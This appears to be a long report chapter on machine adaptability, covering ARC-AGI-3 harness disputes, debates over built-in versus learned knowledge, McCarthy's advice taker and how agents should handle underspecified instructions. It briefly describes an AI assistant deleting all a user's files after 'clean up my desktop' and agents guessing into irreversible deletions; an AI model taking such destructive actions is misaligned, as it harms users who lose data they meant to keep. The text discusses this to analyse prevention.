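In July, researchers at OpenAI were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, even though it could solve old problems in mathematics and finish a Pokémon game. OpenAI attributes much of the low score to the official harness discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not its reasons for them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

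OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of deleting part of it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that its models train and run with these settings, so a test without them doesn't represent real use.

ARC Prize kept the harness simple for several reasons. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that a specially built harness doesn't reliably help on unseen games, and that a score achieved with one partly reflects the intelligence of the people who designed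 the harness. A simple harness also lets ARC Prize compare every company's models under the same conditions.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, though it still believes that a future general AI should be able to win with the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that OpenAI was right about the main obstacle. With the Standard harness, the model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort ARC Prize set. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with the effort set to "none", and every setting cost less. Astra could evidently work out the games, and its trouble with the Standard harness was mostly in remembering what it had worked out.

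The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when it has to rely on its own notes, although it scores slightly lower with the Provider Adapter. People can also read those notes, whereas ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra.

Whether to credit the model with adaptability depends on what the harness contains. We credit someone who solves a puzzle with pencil and paper, because the paper holds no information about the puzzle. The Provider Adapter likewise contains nothing about the games and gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, so it seems fair to credit the model, provided the model also has this memory when people use it. A harness containing strategies for grid games is more like the stack of coffee-machine manuals, because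 its designers have already done some of the learning.

Schema is somewhere in between. It contains no rules for any particular game, but it tells the model to work like a physicist, advice that a more resourceful model might not need. Trying such a harness on a very different task would show how much of the credit belongs to it. If it also helped a robot learn to do laundry, it would be a general aid to learning rather than an aid only for coloured grids.

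The boundary also moves over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside commercial models, just as step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. One idea that could follow the same path won first place in the contest's paper track in December. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors give the model a complete history of its observations and actions and let it search that record with code.

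### What the games leave out

The designers left out language on purpose, so the games don't test whether a system can understand a request or a manual. They also don't involve other people. A kitchen robot, by contrast, may have to deal with a householder who changes her mind or gives it wrong information, and it can often avoid a lot of trouble by asking her a question.

Mistakes also do little harm in these games. Some have an undo key, and the human testers could restart a level whenever they liked. The score counts every action equally, so an action that ruins the position is penalized no more than a harmless one, apart from the extra moves needed to recover. Trial and error is an excellent way to learn such a game, but a robot that used it to learn about a glass coffee pot might break the pot.

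ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can often learn a rule from one observation. A real coffee machine may work nine times and jam the tenth. A learner then needs more evidence to tell whether its rule was wrong or the jam was bad luck.

ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark is aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. ARC Prize has also said that it is looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. It will probably need a different kind of score, because counting the actions needed to reach a goal works only when someone has set the goal in advance.

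## Whether adaptability requires human-like mechanisms

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games by writing down their rules and testing them, much as a careful person might. Designers could leave human limits out of a machine but still copy the mechanisms that make people flexible, such as a feel for how objects behave or a habit of looking for causes. Some researchers think a machine needs these mechanisms to be adaptable. Others think people should stop designing them and let machines develop their own.

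### Frostbite in fifteen minutes

In the 1983 Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift across the screen. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player has to avoid bears, geese and the water, and reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) uses the Atari game Frostbite to compare people with DQN, a neural network from DeepMind. DQN started with almost no built-in knowledge of each game and learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the score. After training, it reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but it did badly at Frostbite.

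| Player | Time spent playing | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Tomer Ullman | 15 minutes | 180% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | up to 20 minutes | 155% |

Random play scores about 1.5%. With full training the improved DQN reached 83%, and another variant reached 96%. Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, first watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube. They clearly learned in minutes what took the networks hundreds of hours. The table doesn't show that they were better players than the professional, because their figures come from single informal sessions, while the professional's is an average over 30, and Ullman had scored only 81% five minutes earlier.

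People can also apply what they have learned to new goals. Lake and colleagues list several that a Frostbite player could adopt immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend narrowly enough to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would need retraining for any of these, and even for a change in the game's colours.

Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to several ingredients. Two appear early in childhood: intuitive physics, which includes the expectation that objects are solid and go on existing, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a game can guess that the character wants rewards and avoids harm, which helps her tell good objects from bad ones. The other ingredients concern learning. People build causal models, which represent what makes things happen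 as well as what tends to go together. They form new ideas by recombining old parts, which is called compositionality. They also learn to learn, so experience with earlier tasks helps them learn the next one faster.

A reviewer objected that people come to Frostbite after years of related experience, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed that "People never start completely from scratch" and said the objection restated their own point. Their answer is fair, but it means the gap in learning time mostly measures the value of good prior knowledge. The knowledge could come from evolution, childhood or an engineer, and Lake and colleagues leave its origin open.

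### What Marcus and Davis would build in

Marcus and Davis take a firmer view in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, which offers eleven lessons from cognitive science. In the lesson on innate knowledge, they write that people are probably born expecting a world of lasting objects that move along connected paths, and with some sense of geometry, quantity and other minds. They would start a machine with a similar grasp of time, space, causality, objects and people, because learning everything from scratch is much harder than it needs to be.

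Abstraction, another of their lessons, means knowing a relation in general as well as particular cases of it. Someone who hears that Laura and Mary are both daughters of Charles and Caroline can infer that they are sisters, even without having heard of the family. Compositionality is easiest to see in language. A speaker who can say that the sailor loved the girl can also say that Maria imagined it, and that Chris wrote an essay about Maria imagining it. A finite brain can therefore understand an unlimited number of sentences.

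Causal knowledge can be useful even when it is rough. People take aspirin because it makes them feel better, though few know the biochemistry. Such knowledge seems especially important for resourcefulness. A guest who knows that a coffee filter holds back the grounds and lets the water through can see that a paper towel might do the same. Knowing only that filters go with coffee machines would give the guest no reason to try it.

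Marcus and Davis also think that concepts belong to larger theories. When the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that had surgery to look and smell like a skunk, they insisted it was still a raccoon, presumably because they had a theory about what makes an animal what it is. A theory like this lets a preschooler infer from one photograph of an iguana that iguanas eat, breathe, grow and die, although the photograph shows none of this.

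Several of the remaining lessons are about the mind's many specialised parts. Marcus and Davis doubt that a single uniform network can be flexible, and they compare two self-driving systems. Nvidia's 2016 network, which turned camera images directly into steering, typically drove for a few hours before a person had to intervene. Waymo's more modular system went thousands of hours without intervention. But the two projects differed in much more than modularity, so the comparison is weak evidence about what adaptability requires.

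Some of their other evidence is now outdated. They cite BERT, a language model that couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Current models answer such questions easily, and learned to do so mostly from text.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes examples from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision,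 networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and other shapes people had chosen.

In each case, Sutton argues, built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress levels off, and a method that makes better use of computing power eventually does better. He gives the falling cost of computing as the main reason. Building in human knowledge also tends to complicate a program, which makes it harder to benefit from more computing power. He would build in only general methods for discovering things, and names search and learning as the two that keep improving with more computation.

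Sutton's examples of what to leave out include simple ideas about space and objects, which Marcus and Davis want to build in. But both sides cite Go in their favour. Marcus and Davis call the winning program a hybrid because it combined neural networks with two kinds of search, while Sutton counts the same result as a victory for search and learning. The vision networks he praises also have some built-in structure. They use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image and so assumes that a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. His lesson is therefore an argument against building in detailed human knowledge, but it allows very general assumptions.

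Experience was also plentiful in all four fields. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and a speech recogniser can train on huge collections of recordings. A robot that meets an unfamiliar coffee machine can't get more experience of it just by using more computing power, so its priors matter more. Those priors don't have to be built by hand, however, because a system can also acquire them by learning other tasks first.

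### Machines that learn their own models

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), Botvinick, Barrett and other DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Hassabis, made a similar argument in reply to Lake and colleagues. They accept almost all the ingredients Lake and colleagues list, but want machines to learn them with as little hand-engineering as possible. They point out that physics and psychology are unusually easy to build in because scientists have studied them for so long, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

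Handwriting illustrates the disagreement. Lake had helped build a program that learns a new character from a single example, as people can, by treating it as a combination of pen strokes. A DeepMind network could also produce plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake and colleagues objected that it needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the stroke program also depended on pretraining, in the form of its designers' experience. Their network could also learn about faces without any changes, whereas pen strokes are useless for that.

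This is a good reply when the goal is adaptability, because a designer has to repeat the work for each new kind of task. Botvinick and colleagues do accept generic assumptions, such as convolution or the idea that a scene consists of objects that affect one another. A network built on the assumption about objects learned how physical systems move and could handle numbers of objects it had never seen. The two teams' views were fairly close by this point, and Botvinick and colleagues suggest the teams may be on "slowly converging paths".

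Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, agree that fast learning requires strong assumptions about the world. They expect machines to get general knowledge of the world from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, without human labels. A system might learn from video, for example, that a cup pushed off a table falls. It could then use a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, to choose a plan for a task it has never practised.

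Language models also learn by self-supervision, since they predict the next word, so this proposal doesn't by itself exclude them. But LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a lab that uses other methods, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that machines should depend less on human data as well as on human design. They argue that a system can't find new knowledge in a record of what people already know, and that it may inherit people's mistakes. A machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton want machines to do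 the same.

Silver and Sutton would base a machine's rewards on the consequences of its actions. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a machine that learns from such judgements can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. It can if its reward depends on whether people enjoy the cake. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and expect machines that learn from experience to find better ones.

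Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that experience can take a system far beyond its human examples, but it doesn't show that the system could have succeeded without them.

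### General models that write explicit rules

Companies built the most adaptable systems of 2026 by training large networks on human text and then using reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers. This approach doesn't match either side's plan. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody gave these models a theory of objects or a list of basic concepts. Their success is strong evidence against the view that people have to build such structure in by hand.

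The games in ARC-AGI-3 can be roughly compared with Frostbite, though they don't test reflexes. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline on games it hadn't seen. The reviewer's complaint about DQN now applies in reverse, because the model starts the game already trained on more text than anyone could read. Lake and colleagues were right that rich prior knowledge makes fast learning possible, but a network could get enough of it from text, without a designer building it in from developmental psychology.

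Yet these models often write explicit rules when given a new problem. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a single task, the defining theme of that year. According to The Decoder, one such system, from the company Poetiq, has GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, then runs and checks the program and fixes any errors. Astra similarly built a small library of code for each game.

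Programs have much of what Marcus and Davis asked for. Variables provide a form of abstraction because they can stand for any object, and programmers can combine small functions into larger ones. A program that predicts what each key will do is also a simple causal model. The AI models therefore use the kind of structure its advocates wanted, although the models learned from data how to produce it.

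Case and Danger measured how well explicit rules work on their own. Their program-search system, AlexNot, has built-in pattern-matchers for concepts that nearly all people share. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle, less than a five-thousandth of what the best contest entry of 2025 spent. Case and Danger call this result "on par" with that year's top three entries, which scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% according to ARC Prize. That is generous, since AlexNot only narrowly beat the third entry, and did so on public puzzles rather than private ones.

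When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. If NVARC alone would have scored about 24%, AlexNot added roughly seven points with almost no extra computation. A version of the program also rediscovered equations from physics, biology and business in small, noisy data sets, so the method is useful beyond coloured grids. But the winner of the 2026 contest scored far higher, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their result suggests that built-in concepts can greatly reduce the computation needed for learning, which matters for a small robot with limited power, but it gives little reason to think such concepts are necessary.

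### How Marcus and Sutton see it now

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, writes that he found the model's results "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that use symbolic models of the world, and an OpenAI product was now explicitly building such models. He thinks the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also regrets that scientists know so little about how Astra works.

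Marcus's claim that explicit models are useful has good support. His case for innate knowledge has much less, because the AI systems seem to have learned this skill through training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to rule out built-in structure, but that isn't evidence for it.

Sutton considers language models both a good and a bad example of his own lesson. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company they founded, he says that absorbing the internet let these models benefit from enormous amounts of computation. But the internet is finite and the world is much bigger, so he expects the models' dependence on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. He was more cautious in his May lecture, where, according to The Tech, he said people will "just have to see" whether another approach supersedes them.

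He also says in the interview that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that they came into conflict only in practice. His strongest complaint is that a language model's parameters never change while people use it. This seriously limits a machine that should improve over months, but it doesn't prevent a model from working out a new game within a single session.

Sutton also claims that no existing system learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed limits this claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered itself. The Schema harness comes close to a counterexample, since a language model using it writes its own simulation of a game and plans with that. Sutton could object that the language model learned many of its concepts from people. That objection matters for his theory of intelligence, but much less to someone who wants a robot that can learn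 to use a new coffee machine.

Sutton's own alternative is a design called OaK, in which an agent sets itself small problems, like a baby trying to get the same sound out of a toy again, and learns what follows from solving them. OaK needs a reliable way to keep learning without losing old knowledge, and Sutton told his audience that "we don't have it yet". Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a learner with no pretraining at all, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Huang and Lin, whose firm is backing the company. If either project produced a system that learned new tasks as quickly as Astra, it would show that human knowledge is only a convenient starting point. In another interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, the interviewer put to Sutton the opposing view that language models could serve as the foundation for learning from experience.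 AlphaProof's use of human proofs makes that view plausible.

### Tools for thinking

In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, written when GPT-3 was new, James McClelland offers an explanation for how a network without built-in symbols can learn to write programs. McClelland, who helped develop neural network models of the mind in the 1980s, thinks formal reasoning doesn't come naturally to people either, and that they learn it by mastering tools their cultures invented, such as number systems, logic and programming. Some cultures have only had words for "very few", "some" and "many", and the decimal notation that makes arithmetic manageable took a long series of inventions.

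If McClelland is right, children and networks can both learn rules from the culture around them, so nobody has to build the rules in. His account fits the record of 2026 better than Marcus's or Sutton's does, because language models were trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and use both on unfamiliar problems. This doesn't prove the account. A direct test would compare how quickly two models learned a new game, if the models differed only in whether their training included mathematics and code.

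On this account, the models use human tools more than human mechanisms. A person and a model can both write a correct program for a maze through quite different internal processes, just as Centaur can predict a forgetful person's choices without forgetting anything. The evidence so far suggests that an adaptable machine needs some way to represent how a situation works and to reuse old parts in new combinations, but not that it has to do this the way a brain does.

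Text and code may be less helpful in a real kitchen. The Claude models were much better at handling written situations than at controlling a simulated robot. An understanding of objects and movement may matter more for physical tasks, whether designers build it in, as Marcus and Davis would like, or the system learns it from video, as LeCun would. Sutton's example of physical resourcefulness is a squirrel, which gets into a bird feeder despite the owner's obstacles and without language, logic or code.

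## Learning a task from poor instructions

People rarely say everything they want. Someone who asks a guest to make coffee expects the guest to know, without being told, to use clean cups and not damage the kitchen. Most requests at home or at work are a few words long and leave the listener to work out the rest. They fall between the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come with no instructions, and a good recipe, which comes with nearly complete ones.

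Complete instructions for making coffee in any kitchen would have to cover every cupboard, every machine and every mishap. Writing them would amount to programming, even in plain English. A machine that needs such instructions therefore leaves most of the work to its owner, and it can't help with a task the owner doesn't understand in detail. An adaptable machine should need far less help than clear, complete instructions provide.

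### The advice taker

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted people to be able to instruct a machine much as they instruct each other. In November 1958, he presented a plan for a program called the advice taker at a conference in Teddington, England. He and Minsky described it in an MIT progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences, which state facts, as well as imperative ones, which give commands.

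In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) observed that programmers instructed computers almost entirely by commands, whereas people mostly describe the situation to each other and add a few commands to say what they want. He thought each method had its advantages. A machine can carry out commands quickly and without prior knowledge. Descriptions let it use what it already knows, and their order matters less, so the instructor can add an afterthought. The instructor also doesn't need to know much about the machine's current state.

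McCarthy ultimately wanted a program that learned from experience as well as people do, but he held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. He gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position. Neither it nor any other program of the time could have discovered an abstract principle of play. McCarthy thought the first step was a program that could understand such a principle when told it.

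He illustrated the idea with a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The man gives the program only that goal. The program finds out where he is and combines this with facts it already has: his car is at home, his home and the airport are in the same county, people can walk around a home, and they can drive around a county. It deduces that he can walk to the car and then drive to the airport, so it tells him to walk to the car.

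McCarthy insisted on storing only facts that any machine with a human's ability to find its way around would already have. He left out "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". Supplying that fact just for this problem would have been cheating, because a person who knows *n* places in the county doesn't remember *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate facts about driving between them (435 facts for 30 places).

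The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He admitted he was caricaturing McCarthy when he described him as assuming that a machine could do difficult tasks if somebody specified its program carelessly enough. Bar-Hillel asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, and pointed out that the example ignored the time of the flight and the distance to the airport. He also doubted that a machine with millions of facts in memory could pick out the relevant ones.

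McCarthy replied that he hadn't proposed specifying anything carelessly, and that the example was meant to show kinds of reasoning rather than solve a practical problem. He accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but expected building one to be easy once researchers had solved the conceptual difficulties. Bar-Hillel was closer to the truth, because selecting the relevant facts turned out to be very hard. The language models that now do it fairly well learned from huge amounts of text instead of using a longer version of McCarthy's list. The question about the taxi was also a good one, because "Get me to the airport" leaves out the traveller's budget, deadline and luggage, and a helpful listener has to think of them.

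In 2017 Laird and a large group of colleagues described a modern version of McCarthy's aim, which they called interactive task learning. A machine learns what a task is and how to do it better through natural interaction with a person while it attempts the task. DQN, by contrast, never had to learn what its task was, because each Atari game's score defined it. McCarthy's advice taker mainly took in what it was told, while a machine that learns interactively can also ask questions, try something and let the person correct it.

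### Four kinds of poor instruction

Instructions can be poor in at least four ways.

| Kind | Example | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Make coffee for ten" | This could mean ten people or ten o'clock |
| Incomplete | "Make me a coffee" | The speaker hasn't mentioned strength, milk or sugar |
| Mistaken | "Get a filter from the top drawer" | The top drawer contains only cutlery |
| Contradictory | "Never use the silver pot", and later "Serve the guests from the silver pot" | No action obeys both instructions as worded |

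Researchers call an instruction underspecified if it leaves out information the listener needs to work out what the speaker wants. The term covers incomplete instructions and many ambiguous ones. One request can have several faults. For example, "Clear out the old reports" is ambiguous because "clear out" could mean archive or delete, and incomplete because it leaves out how old a report has to be.

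A listener can often find an ambiguity or contradiction in instructions by examining the words. Gaps are harder to notice because the listener has to know something about the task. For example, a robot that had never come across milk in coffee would not think to ask about it.

A listener may be unable to detect a mistake until they try to follow the instruction. A robot that opens the top drawer and finds only cutlery has still learned that the householder wants it to use a filter and believes she owns some, so it makes sense to look in the other drawers. A sensible guest would probably take the instruction about the silver pot as an exception for visitors, so thinking about why the speaker said each thing may resolve the contradiction.

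### Inferring the task

A listener can treat the speaker's words as evidence about what she wants. Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to clear out the old reports. The agent first lists the tasks she might have in mind, which here are archiving and deleting. It then estimates how likely she was to want each one before she said anything, and how likely she would be to choose these words if she wanted it. Bayes' rule combines the two estimates:

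P(task | words) = P(words | task) × P(task) / P(words)

P(task | words) is the probability that she wants the task, given what she said. P(task) is its probability before she spoke, and P(words | task) is the probability that someone who wanted the task would say those words. P(words) is the overall probability of hearing those words, which the agent finds by adding P(words | task) × P(task) over every task on its list.

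Say that people in this office want old reports archived 90% of the time and deleted 10% of the time. "Clear out" suggests deletion more strongly, so the agent estimates that a person who wanted deletion would use those words 45% of the time, and a person who wanted archiving only 20% of the time. The agent multiplies these estimates by how common each wish is, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for archiving and 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 for deletion. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.225, gives a probability of 0.8 for archiving and 0.2 for deletion. Archiving is still four times as likely, despite the wording, because people in the office want it so much more often.

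The agent also has to consider what a mistake would cost. Suppose that doing what she meant is worth 10, archiving reports she wanted deleted costs 2, and deleting reports she wanted archived costs 100. The average values are

Archive: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Delete: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78

If the agent asks and she gives a clear answer, it can do the right thing and earn 10, minus a penalty for asking. Asking is therefore best if the penalty is less than 2.4 (10 − 7.6). The next table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

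| Chance that she meant archiving | Value of archiving | Value of deleting | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.76 | −97.8 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 7.6 | −78 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4 | −45 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.4 | −12 | 9.6 |
| 2% | −1.76 | 7.8 | 2.2 |

An agent that is 98% sure she meant archiving has little reason to ask. If it is instead 98% sure she meant deletion, it has about nine times as much to gain from asking, because wrongly deleting is much worse than wrongly archiving. Deletion is the better guess only when the agent is more than about 90% sure of it. A rule such as "ask when you are less than 95% sure" would therefore work badly, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

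### Trying something reversible

Archiving is also easy to undo. The agent could archive the reports, tell the manager what it did, and delete them if she objects. If having to correct the agent subtracts 3 from the value of the result, this plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7, or 9.4. That is better than asking first whenever a question subtracts more than 0.6. The threshold is this low because she has to correct the agent only one time in five, while a question interrupts her every time.

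This depends on her noticing. If the agent archives the reports without telling her, she has no good chance to correct its guess. Some actions are also harder to undo than they look. The agent can retract an email to the whole company, but people may already have read it.

In the calculation, her answers were always correct. Suppose instead that 5% of them are wrong, perhaps because she is busy and thinks the agent means a different folder. An agent that always obeys her answer now averages 5.48 before the deduction for asking, which is worse than archiving without asking. It would do better to treat her answer as further evidence of what she wants. If she says "delete", there is still a 17% chance that she wants the reports archived, and archiving remains the better choice. If she says "delete" a second time, and errors in the two answers are independent, that chance falls to about 1% and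 deleting becomes the better choice.

This is a decent argument for asking twice before erasing something valuable. But people used to confirmation boxes often click "yes" without reading, and then the second answer adds very little to the first.

Bayes' rule can't lead the agent to a task it never considered. The manager might want the old reports moved to another cabinet so that she can use the shelf. If the agent considers only archiving and deletion, it will give those two a combined probability of 100% however she phrases the request. Asking "Should I archive or delete them?" might not reveal the problem, but asking "What would you like me to do with them?" probably would. Open questions take more effort to answer, so they are most useful when the agent doesn't know the office or the person well.

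The agent's estimates of harm are also guesses. An agent that doesn't know that the law requires the company to keep its reports for seven years will greatly underestimate the harm of deleting them, and may not ask first. To interpret instructions well, an agent therefore needs a lot of ordinary knowledge about the world, as Bar-Hillel suspected.

### How well language models follow instructions

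Early large language models had trouble even with clear instructions. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave one the kind of instructions that researchers write for paid online workers. The tasks ranged from finding, say, the third word of a sentence to writing new examples for a research dataset. The model did badly on all of them, even with lenient marking, and often did not follow explicit instructions.

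A model can also do a task well without understanding its instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, trained several models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote over 30 prompt templates, including some that described the task and others that were misleading or irrelevant. A misleading template might ask for a different judgement about the same two sentences. With only a few training examples, the models often learned just as fast from misleading and irrelevant templates as from those that described the task.

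Webson and Pavlick found that the words models had to answer with, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the meaning of the whole prompt for every model and dataset they tested with a few examples. Results were mixed for models that were trained to follow instructions and received no examples. The models given examples had apparently learned the task mainly from those examples, so their scores were poor evidence that they had understood the request.

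In 2023 Webson, Pavlick and two colleagues tested whether people would also fail with such odd prompts by giving them prompts of the same kinds. Like the models, people did well when the instructions were irrelevant, because they could work out what the task probably was. But people followed misleading instructions, while the models did not. A model that gives the intended answer despite a misleading instruction may seem to have recognized a mistake, when the instruction only had too little effect on its answer to mislead it.

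### What users leave out

By 2025, models had become much better at following instructions, and researchers turned to studying what users leave out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the prompts developers write when they build a language model into an application. They found that, by default, models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time.

That figure is quite high for requirements nobody stated, but it doesn't show how well the models inferred what a particular developer wanted. A model can meet an unstated requirement because most people want the same thing. In terms of Bayes' rule, its success may come entirely from a good prior. The missing requirements that matter most are often unusual, such as a travel company's policy of never recommending a certain airline, and a good prior is least likely to supply those.

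Yang and colleagues also found that these guesses were fragile. Underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change to the model or the prompt, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. A developer might not notice that an application depended on a model's default until a new model had a different one.

Writing every requirement into the prompt did not consistently help, because the models could follow only so many instructions at once and the requirements sometimes conflicted. Standard tools for improving prompts helped little, while a method that Yang and colleagues designed around the requirements improved performance by an average of 4.8% over the alternatives. They recommend that developers keep looking for missing requirements and checking whether the application meets them, which seems more realistic than hoping to think of everything at the start.

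People also add details as they go along. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations and six kinds of task, the models' average performance was 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original wording. Splitting the instructions therefore lost little information, and most of the drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

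The researchers found that models often made assumptions early in a conversation, gave a full answer too soon and then relied on it too much. If a person asks for a restaurant recommendation and mentions two messages later that she is vegetarian, the model might only slightly change its original list of steakhouses. In a separate test with 31 instructions, each split into two to eight pieces, the models' performance dropped even with two pieces.

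The calculation about the reports may overstate the value of asking questions, because it assumed that an agent will use a clear answer correctly. An agent that has already settled on a guess may ask a good question, receive a good answer and still act on its guess. Until models reliably use the answers they get, a user can collect the missing details and start again with a single complete message. That works, but the user is then doing some of the work that an adaptable helper should do.

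These two studies date from May 2025 and tested models that companies have since replaced several times. Current models probably do better, so the exact percentages are best read as results from that year. The mechanisms deserve more attention, because a default can still change when a company replaces a model, and any listener can become attached to an early guess.

### Guessing too freely and asking too often

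An agent that guesses freely can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. If a long job involves 20 unclear details and the agent guesses each correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting them all right, assuming the guesses are independent. An agent that works for hours without supervision can also build many later steps on one early misunderstanding, so the mistake does more harm the longer the agent continues.

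If the agent asked about all 20 details, the manager might reasonably decide to do the job herself. People also answer carelessly when asked too many questions, so the agent would learn less from the important ones. The agent should ask only about the few details where a wrong guess would cause serious problems and be hard to undo, and choose sensible defaults for the rest. It can list those defaults when it reports back, so that the manager can correct any she dislikes.

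The timing of questions also matters. A question the manager could answer in ten seconds at five in the afternoon may delay the agent all night if it comes up after she has gone home. An agent that looks through the job before starting can ask its questions together while she is still there. It could also work on the parts that don't depend on her answers.

Many tests of language models can't measure this skill because they allow only one reply and mark it right or wrong, so a lucky guess scores higher than a question. Training a model to do well on such tests would encourage it to guess. A fairer test would include each request in two versions, one complete and one missing a detail. Researchers could then count how often an agent asks about the complete version, where a question is unnecessary, and how often it guesses on the incomplete one. They would also need to give more weight to guesses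 that cause serious harm. Because people often guess wrong too, researchers would need to give them the same requests for comparison.

### OpenAI's rules for when instructions run out

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an AI assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI told models to consider which actions depend on their assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, and take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. This is close to the reasoning about the old reports, though OpenAI used words instead of numbers.

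The 2025 version handles contradictory instructions with what OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. If two instructions have equal authority, the later one normally replaces the earlier. Guidelines rank below all of these, and a model can set them aside based on context. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. If two of OpenAI's most basic rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

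The 2025 version also tells models not to apply instructions they suspect are mistaken. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

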